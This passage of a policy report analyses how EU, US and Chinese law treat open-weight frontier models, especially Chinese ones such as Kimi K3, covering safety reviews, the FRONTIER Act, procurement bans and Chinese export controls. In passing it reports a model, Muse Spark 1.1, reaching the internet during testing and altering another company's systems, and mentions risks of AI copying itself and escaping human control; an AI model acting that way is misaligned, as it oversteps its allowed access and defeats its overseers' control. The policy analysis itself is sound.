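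A sentence in the licence is less certain to be enough when Europeans can still download the files. The guidelines' example concerns a model supplied outside the EU, whereas a public repository makes the model available inside it. A developer would have a stronger case if it also blocked European visitors, though they could get the files from someone else. The law firm Slaughter and May similarly asks how a foreign company with a finished AI system could show that use in Europe was unauthorised, except by pointing to its terms.

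If exclusion does work, the duties pass to whoever brings the model into Europe. A small software company in Lyon that built a product on an excluded model could become the provider of a model with systemic risk, responsible for documenting training it did not do and cannot inspect. Most such companies would choose another model, but someone planning a cyberattack would ignore the licence. The developer would lose European customers and probably also the right to call the model open-source under the Act, because the licence would no longer let everyone use it.

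## United States law and restrictions on Chinese models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act. American lawmakers have instead pursued two approaches. One imposes safety duties on developers according to the kind of model they train, wherever they are based, and the other restricts models because Chinese companies made them. By December 2026, several states had passed laws taking the first approach, and the second had kept DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies. Neither had done much about a model like Kimi K3, which is both Chinese and open-weight.

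### Duties under state law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives California no power to stop a release.

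New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

California's definitions, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, depend on computing power and revenue and make no exception for foreign companies or published weights. But the law probably does not yet bind any Chinese publisher, because even Kimi K3 is very probably below the compute threshold.

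Even a Chinese company that crossed the threshold could be hard to take to court. A judge would first have to find that the company had enough contact with California. That would be easier to show for a company that sells API access to Californian businesses than for one that only posts model files online.

The duties also suit closed models better, because a developer that cannot monitor downloaded copies may never learn of an incident it would have had to report.

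### The voluntary federal review

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order signed shortly before 4 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) says that by August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, and that open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt.

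Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials wanted those restrictions as retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would have been a mistake, but thinks the campaign went too far if it also spared open models from safety reviews.

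His best example is Meta. During cybersecurity testing, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling access to the model. It also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, Meta could skip the review for the newer model because it planned to publish the weights, even though doing so would mean giving up control of the model.

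This is backwards, because publishing weights is irreversible and an open-weight model therefore needs review before release more than a closed one does.

The review is also less voluntary than it sounds. MacCarthy points out that a company that refuses to cooperate has to worry about export controls or other intervention. That threat works on OpenAI but would be much weaker against DeepSeek, even if the administration did want to review Chinese models.

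### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for mandatory federal duties is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table shows the duties in the July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

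| Developer | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over 36 months | Accept continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

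On paper, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers foreign companies. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model.

The bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so the release may need its own assessment. If K3 had been above the threshold and the bill had been law, Moonshot could have had to publish one report for the hosted service and another for the weights 11 days later. The duty to protect weights against theft applies only to weights that are not public.

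The bill's definition of catastrophic risk partly addresses the marginal-risk problem. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model already gives them. The bill is less clear about practical help with a weapon, which it counts only if the help is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that anything a downloadable model can do is publicly available.

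The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. An order could block the release of weights that a developer had announced but not yet published, as was the case for two weeks with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. After publication, it would be of as little use as the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn. The same section would bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other means.

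The bigger gap is the compute threshold. It is the same as California's, so the bill would probably not cover any Chinese model discussed so far, including K3. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Yet the bill requires the official to consider more efficient training, which is a reason to lower it.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline, without the full text. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the same areas, and its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. The new outline would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that it would also require on-site assessors to continuously assess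 any company that develops the most powerful models and has spent $5 billion on AI in three years. Published accounts of the outline mention no change for open weights or foreign companies, so the July text is still the best guide to both.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so she would have to introduce hers again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

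### Restrictions on Chinese companies

The clearest restriction by country of origin is a Department of Homeland Security order that excludes DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Members of Congress have since asked for the restrictions to go beyond DeepSeek.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies and faces limits on doing business with them. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House homeland security and China committees, were among those who asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Alibaba and Tencent are now on the list. A listing does not stop a private company such as Airbnb from using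 Alibaba's Qwen.

The Commerce Department's Entity List has a similar limitation. It restricts what Americans can sell to listed companies but doesn't stop them from using those companies' products. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its former name, Zhipu. Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July 2026.

Kimi K3's release that month led officials to consider much broader measures. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial dealings with Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and mandatory disclosure. In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX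 and Amazon later joined them, although at least OpenAI and Google compete with those models.

By early December there was no public sign that the administration had adopted the broader restrictions on private companies. The news site Semafor reported that the United States was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing was promising to retaliate.

### Penalties for distillation

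American developers accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. The House China committee found that Chinese groups spread their requests across thousands of fraudulent accounts to avoid detection.

In April 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models in this way, and then consider adding them to the Entity List or using emergency economic powers against them. The China committee also wanted the Justice Department to consider prosecutions and the Commerce Department to assess DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. None of this had visibly led to a penalty by December.

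The dispute over Moonshot's K3 shows how hard an accusation of distillation can be to prove. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the director of the White House science office said on 22 July that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. Officials alleged that the company had copied Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have affected K3.

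Just Security argues that using national security powers to protect a company's intellectual property is an abuse, and that American developers should complain to the International Trade Commission instead. The commission can block imported goods that violate patents, copyrights or trade secrets. But distillation mainly breaches a company's terms of use, so the company would first have to show that the distillation also violated one of those rights. The commission may also lack power over downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's authority covers physical goods, not data sent electronically.

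Supporters of penalties also argue that distillation is unsafe because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. This concern is real, but a model with the same abilities is just as dangerous if its developer built it without distillation. Penalties could slow the spread of dangerous abilities if distillation is an important source of them. They would not affect GLM-5.3's hacking skills if, as Z.ai reports, those came from the company's own post-training.

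### The House committees' report

In late November 2026 Garbarino and Moolenaar published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their staff collected documents and written answers from three companies and consulted federal agencies, security specialists and academics, sometimes in classified briefings.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. The company said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese models it used only through approved American providers, according to the magazine Outlook India. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility".

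Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere released its Composer 2 coding model in March and disclosed only afterwards that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. Programmers who used Composer 2 before the disclosure could not have known that they were relying on a Chinese model.

DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. According to Uren, it treats all their inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks the model files against cryptographic fingerprints and uses overlapping guardrails.

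The committees did not establish that any of this had caused a cyberattack or a leak. They warned that ordinary security tests might miss hidden problems. Uren finds this warning vague because the same could be true of any AI system. He is more impressed by the economic findings. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and the committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight models that match the Chinese on price and performance. Amazon's Ergo, released about ten days later, did not close the performance gap.

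The report has twelve recommendations. The table groups the main measures that Yeni Şafak and Uren describe.

| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Exclude Chinese models from sensitive uses | Ban them from government systems and federal contract work; remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure; stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them |
| Find out where they are | Set standards for identifying a model's origin; create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product |
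| Detect problems | Improve federal testing of foreign models; share intelligence on AI threats; coordinate incident reports through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA; set up an independent board to investigate serious cases |
| Limit Chinese progress | Act against distillation; examine sales of American training data to Chinese developers; tighten chip controls |
| Offer an alternative | Support American open-weight models with public computing, shared testing and government purchases; agree common standards with allies |

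None of these had become law when the report was published. In September, Congress advanced a bill with related aims, promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The bill of materials would be useful whatever one thinks of the bans. If Anysphere's customers had known that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, they could have looked up CAISI's tests of Moonshot's models or run their own. If someone later found a fault in Ergo, the same list would show which products contained it. Support for American open-weight models would also help companies like Airbnb, but it would not make the models safer unless the government attached conditions to the money. The most unusual part of the plan, which Uren likes, is to find a lawful way for American open-weight developers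 to train on the answers of leading American models. That could also spread dangerous abilities faster, since the resulting models would be free to download.

### Safety and the other concerns

In letters to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, the committees raised concerns about data security, censorship, theft and misuse by terrorists more or less together, as quoted in IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. These concerns call for different measures, and some no longer apply when an American company runs the weights itself.

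| Concern | When an American company runs the weights itself | Measure that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Remains, and applies to American open-weight models too | Safety tests for all capable models |
| User data reaching China | Largely disappears | Limits on services that Chinese companies run |
| Censorship and propaganda | Remains in the weights, though further training can reduce it | Tests for political bias, and disclosure of the model's origin |
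| Hidden vulnerabilities | Remain possible | Precautions such as DoorDash's |
| Dependence on Chinese developers | Existing copies keep working, but better versions may stop coming | Competitive American models |

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy quoted by Semafor, argues that data exposure depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. When Airbnb runs Qwen through an American provider, its customers' messages need not reach Alibaba.

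Censorship is built into the model, so running the model on another server does not remove it. But how much harm the censorship does depends on how the model is used. A slanted answer about Tiananmen Square matters in a school's history tutoring program but hardly at all in a program that sorts delivery complaints.

The argument about dependence is mainly economic. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, describes a cycle in which cheap open models attract users, whose improvements make the models better and attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A government may reasonably want to avoid relying on a rival for such a basic technology, but that reason would hold even if every Chinese model were perfectly safe. Calling dependence a safety problem makes Chinese developers less likely to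 take real safety requests seriously.

### Free speech and export controls

A ban on downloading Chinese models could violate the First Amendment because the models are already published online, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, according to Outlook India. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unsettled whether the same protection covers weights, which nobody can read the way programmers read code, although researchers do study and discuss them. Americans also have some right to receive publications from abroad.

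The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025, however, gives some support to restrictions on Chinese models. The Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, relying on the government's concern about the data the app collected from Americans. That reasoning would support restrictions on DeepSeek's app much better than restrictions on its weights. A ban meant to keep out Chinese censorship would be even harder to defend, because the government would be objecting to the content of the model's output.

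The 1977 law behind the emergency powers that officials considered in July does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Whether model weights count is also untested, but a developer or an American user would raise the question in court.

Export controls offer even less basis for restricting Chinese models, because they do not stop an American company from downloading one. Just Security calls the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling" for this reason. In January 2025 the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule set the first controls on exporting model weights, covering the most advanced closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and no equivalent control on weights has replaced it. Even a new one would mainly affect American publishers,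 such as Amazon, which publishes Ergo.

The government has much more freedom as a customer. It can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models without forbidding anyone to publish or read anything. Chan and Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, both recommended procurement rules and publishing security findings as more workable than a ban. Procurement rules can also affect private companies, since a software firm that wants federal contracts may stop using Kimi rather than maintain two versions of its product.

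### Admitting any model that passes a safety test

Just Security proposes combining the two approaches by making safety tests a condition of access to the American market. Any sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could later withdraw a model if further testing revealed a problem. Chinese models would be held to the same tests as American ones.

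The proposal has some support from opposing sides. Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter and wants measures against Chinese developers that distil American models, but it also favours testing all sufficiently capable models. The signatories accepted "proportionate safeguards" in their letter. Each side has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and many signatories build on Chinese models.

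Critics object that testing an open-weight model is pointless because attackers will remove its safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them, and that this is no reason to go without safeguards. His reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the user's account.

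A better answer is to test the model after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But an open model could then fail while an equally capable closed model passed, because the closed model's developer controls access to it. The rule would apply equally to American and Chinese developers, but it would in effect ban publishing weights above a certain level of ability. Amazon might have to keep a future version of Ergo closed for the same reason that Moonshot lost the American market.

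Such a ban would hurt defenders. If GLM-5.2 had failed the test in June, Hugging Face would have had no approved model of similar ability to run on its own machines in July, while an attacker abroad could still have downloaded GLM-5.2. MacCarthy answers a similar objection by comparing bans on dangerous models with bans on guns, which some people also ignore. He adds that American law can reach the platforms that store models and the cloud companies that run them. Enforcing a ban against these companies would make a banned model harder for ordinary users to get, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't need them. An exception for vetted security teams would reduce the harm to defenders, although someone would have to decide quickly who qualifies.

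The test would do the most good if a developer took it before publishing. Some Chinese developers have more reason to cooperate than others. Moonshot could lose income from its agreements with large hosts if the American ones had to stop offering K3. DeepSeek would lose less because its licence is more permissive, though it also sells API access. A developer that expected to fail could publish without taking the test. The weights would then have spread before the American government acted, and it could punish only the company's American customers and hosts.

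Chinese companies may also not want to give an unreleased model to an agency of the US Commerce Department for testing. Just Security notes that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit their models before offering them to the public there, so Beijing could hardly object to such a requirement in principle, though it could still object to a US agency running the tests. A fair procedure would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, especially since some American officials openly want Chinese models to lose market share.

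A requirement to get approval before publishing would face a stronger free-speech challenge than a procurement rule, because it would also apply to American researchers. Congress could reduce the risk of such a challenge by regulating the commercial hosting and sale of capable models but not the publication of research. Such a law would miss people who download the weights and run them privately, but it would cover most businesses that use the largest models.

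No safety test will satisfy people who worry mainly about economic dependence, because a cheap Chinese model that passed would have official approval and might spread faster. That is a reason to invest in American alternatives, but it does not make the model more dangerous. A safety test is a better basis for safety policy than nationality because it would restrict dangerous American models and allow harmless Chinese ones. Restrictions by origin make more sense for government systems, where even a small risk of espionage or sudden loss of support can justify paying more for another model.

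The federal review currently works against the proposal because it leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more influence in its safety talks with China if access to the American market depended on passing the same tests. The administration's exclusion gives up that influence and requires nothing of the American companies that publish open-weight models.

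## China's rules for its own developers

The Chinese government can pressure Moonshot or DeepSeek in ways that the EU and US governments cannot, because the companies' staff, offices and bank accounts are in China. It could certainly stop them from publishing weights, by law or other means, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. By December 2026 it had not done so. Its most developed binding rules covered services for people in China, and its plan to control exports of the strongest models was still a draft.

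| Rule | Force | Effect on weights published abroad | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding | None; they apply to public services in China | Mostly political and social content |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but without detailed duties for companies | None by itself | AI risks in general |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy with duties for developers | Hard to apply to copies the developer does not run | Loss of control and security |
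| National standard for agent safety | Mandatory once finished; still in drafting | Undecided | Agent safety |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advice | No duty | Broad, including loss of control |
| Registration of technology exports (October 2026) | Binding | Applies to listed technologies | State security and trade secrets |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft | A licence for the strongest models, automatic for open releases | State security and trade secrets |

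### Services for the Chinese public

The Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, regulate services, not models, as Hogue-Spears (2026) explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must follow them, but research and internal tools are exempt. Under Article 17, a company must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 services.

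Regulators have shown that they will make companies wait. Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished the measures, according to The Standard. Baidu released its Ernie Bot 16 days after the measures took effect.

A company that only uploads weights to Hugging Face for users abroad is not offering a service to the Chinese public, so the measures do not require it to file. Most developers also run a chatbot in China, which they must file. But most of the testing for a filing concerns political and social content, so a model can pass the tests and still be good at building cyberattacks.

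Hogue-Spears thinks regulators could close this gap without a new law. They already collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls. They could add a report on advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, another review after retraining, and conditions on who gets access. This would work well for a chatbot or an API. Hogue-Spears expects open weights to be the hardest case, because nobody can recall them and they have been China's most successful way of spreading its models abroad.

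New legislation has so far added little. Article 20, a recent addition to the Cybersecurity Law, commits the state to supervising AI security but sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. In April 2026 ten government agencies issued trial rules on ethics reviews of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The rules build on a system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work.

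### Agents and loss of control

China's rules on agents come closer to the frontier safety norms. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Developers should also guard against poisoned training data and manipulated algorithms, tell users about an agent's autonomous decisions and leave the final decision to the user.

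A developer can do most of this for an agent on its own servers. It can't block an agent that someone in Brazil has built from downloaded weights, and it may never learn that the agent exists. The policy could still influence open-weight models indirectly if developers train them to accept interruption, since every copy would have that behaviour until somebody removed it.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could matter a great deal for open weights if it requires models to pass tests before release, but if it covers only agents in use in China, it will have the same limits as the rules for chatbots.

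The AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts prepared under the CAC's guidance, is not legally binding. It is separate from the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its first version, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added a principle of preventing loss of control, graded systems by their intelligence and scale of use, and recommended circuit breakers under human authority. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The series shows that Chinese officials took extreme risks seriously before most Chinese developers had published anything about them.

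### What the October draft lists

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue that governs technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and need a licence for those it restricts. They can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

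The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies in the draft's prohibited class and 17 in the restricted class. The prohibited class includes AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the class also includes high-performance agents for such sensitive settings and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

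For open-weight developers, the most important restricted item is the core technology of large models. It covers weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
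- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is among the world's top ten in overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

The compute threshold is the same as California's and currently covers no Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The size threshold covers four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. K3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which keeps its training compute low, so total size is a better test for such models. But a developer could easily avoid the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

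The top-ten condition could cover almost any popular model because the draft does not specify a ranking, and rankings often differ. A model could need a licence for ranking in the top ten by usage, or even by safety. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that is clearly not the world's most capable, might need one because it was OpenRouter's most-used model in the week after its release.

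Training data can also bring a model under the draft. "Important data" is information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. A model trained on it would need an export licence unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total. The 0.1 percent exception would also require the developer to take security measures, prevent the model from reproducing the data, and show that the data had not substantially improved research into the field's core technology. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on important data. The law firm, however, treats important data as a separate reason for control, so K3 would probably fall under the draft because of its size alone.

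The ministry's stated reasons include keeping AI under human control and keeping malicious code away from "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk sorts the draft's entries by whether they protect intellectual property or state security, and puts the entry on frontier models mainly under intellectual property. The draft also controls technology for minority languages, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. ChinaTalk's groups of AI controls include one for cyber capabilities but none for help with biological weapons, though the biomedical part of the draft prohibits exporting certain technologies for working with pathogens.

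### How the draft treats each route abroad

The same model could face different rules depending on how a company supplies it to foreigners. The table applies to models in the restricted class and is based on the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, which IT之家 reproduced, and the law firm's interpretation of those answers.

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
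| A lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights on the company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Weights published for everyone | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

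Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to K3 with 3 trillion parameters. If a bank in Singapore wants a private copy, Moonshot needs an ordinary licence, and officials can ask who the bank is and what it will do with the model. If Moonshot publishes the weights, it needs only an automatic licence, and the ministry says such exports can "basically" go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The bank can then download the same weights without any licence.

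This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way of preventing misuse. Beijing wants foreigners to build on Chinese models but does not want a competitor to buy the training code or data, which publishing weights does not reveal. A private sale to a known bank carries less risk of misuse than publication, yet the draft, like the American review that exempts open-weight models, is most lenient towards the least reversible kind of release.

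The automatic licence would still give the government advance notice of each top model's release, which it does not have now. The European Commission cannot count on such notice from a Chinese company. Chinese officials could use the time before release to telephone the company, even if the rule gave them no grounds to refuse the licence.

Malicious-code technology is the exception because it is on the prohibited list, and companies can get licences, automatic or otherwise, only for restricted technologies. It is therefore crucial whether a general-purpose model could be put on that list. GLM-5.3, for example, can build working attacks, but Z.ai made it mainly for programming. Jincheng Tongda & Neal thinks it may matter whether a system is specially or mainly intended for sensitive targets, which would exclude general-purpose models. The draft classes AI that helps find security flaws as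 restricted because defenders use it too. If officials instead judged models by their capabilities, publishing the most capable open-weight models could become illegal.

### The registration duty

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers exports begun but not finished by 16 October.

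The duty covers foreign takeovers because of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for roughly $2 billion. In April 2026, China's state planner ordered the companies to undo the deal.

Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the duty. They report the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. These details suit a sale better than an upload to Hugging Face, which may have no contract, no price and thousands of recipients. But the form also has a space for exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so a cautious company would probably register.

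Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax told Reuters that its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. ChinaTalk lists no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters, so the company may have registered because of the top-ten condition or simply to be safe.

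This registration is not a licence, although The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls it an approval. Nothing indicates that officials tested the models for dangerous abilities. Some businesses welcomed the procedure. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026), the founder of an AI start-up said that smaller companies had previously expanded abroad cautiously because they had to guess where the limits were.

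### What is undecided

The public could comment until 15 November. Akin wrote in late November that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were still unsettled, and that the ministry had not released all the details of the easier procedures. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

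The ministry has yet to say which rankings count for the top-ten condition, or how a company could challenge its place in one. It is also unclear whether a developer would need a new licence for each update. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that lawyers at the firm Dacheng, quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, found that the October text differed from a draft a few months earlier and adopted several of the companies' suggestions. The final version may therefore change again.

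The delay gives developers a reason to release their largest models sooner, because anything published before the final rule will already be public and therefore outside the controls. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period, though there is no evidence that it chose the date for this reason.

### Proposals for tiered release

Several Chinese legal scholars would regulate open weights more strictly than the October draft does. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a May 2026 roundtable on open-source technology held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.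 Core technology that affects national security would normally stay unpublished or be available only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The part on weapons resembles a red line, but the part on vulnerabilities is too broad if taken literally. Nearly every good programming model can find some flaws, and defenders would lose those models too.

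Chen's scheme differs from the October draft mainly in its treatment of the frontier tier. Moonshot would have to pass a security assessment under Chen's scheme before publishing a successor to K3, whereas the draft provides for an automatic licence. Huang's list differs even more from the draft because it would cover biological weapons.

Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Cheung and Wang add that the commerce ministry convened these meetings, and that officials there raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reported that the talks were still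 going on later that month.

Foreign commentators sometimes conflated the scholars' tiers with the ministry's talks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) cautioned that there was then no published rule, only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal. Yuyuan Tantian explained the tiers to a general audience in late July, which suggests some official interest. But the ministry's October draft set out a much less strict procedure for open releases.

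### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot changed

The companies changed their conduct before the rule was final. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights, so users could no longer download the full version. Tencent cut back Hy4's cyber functions before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

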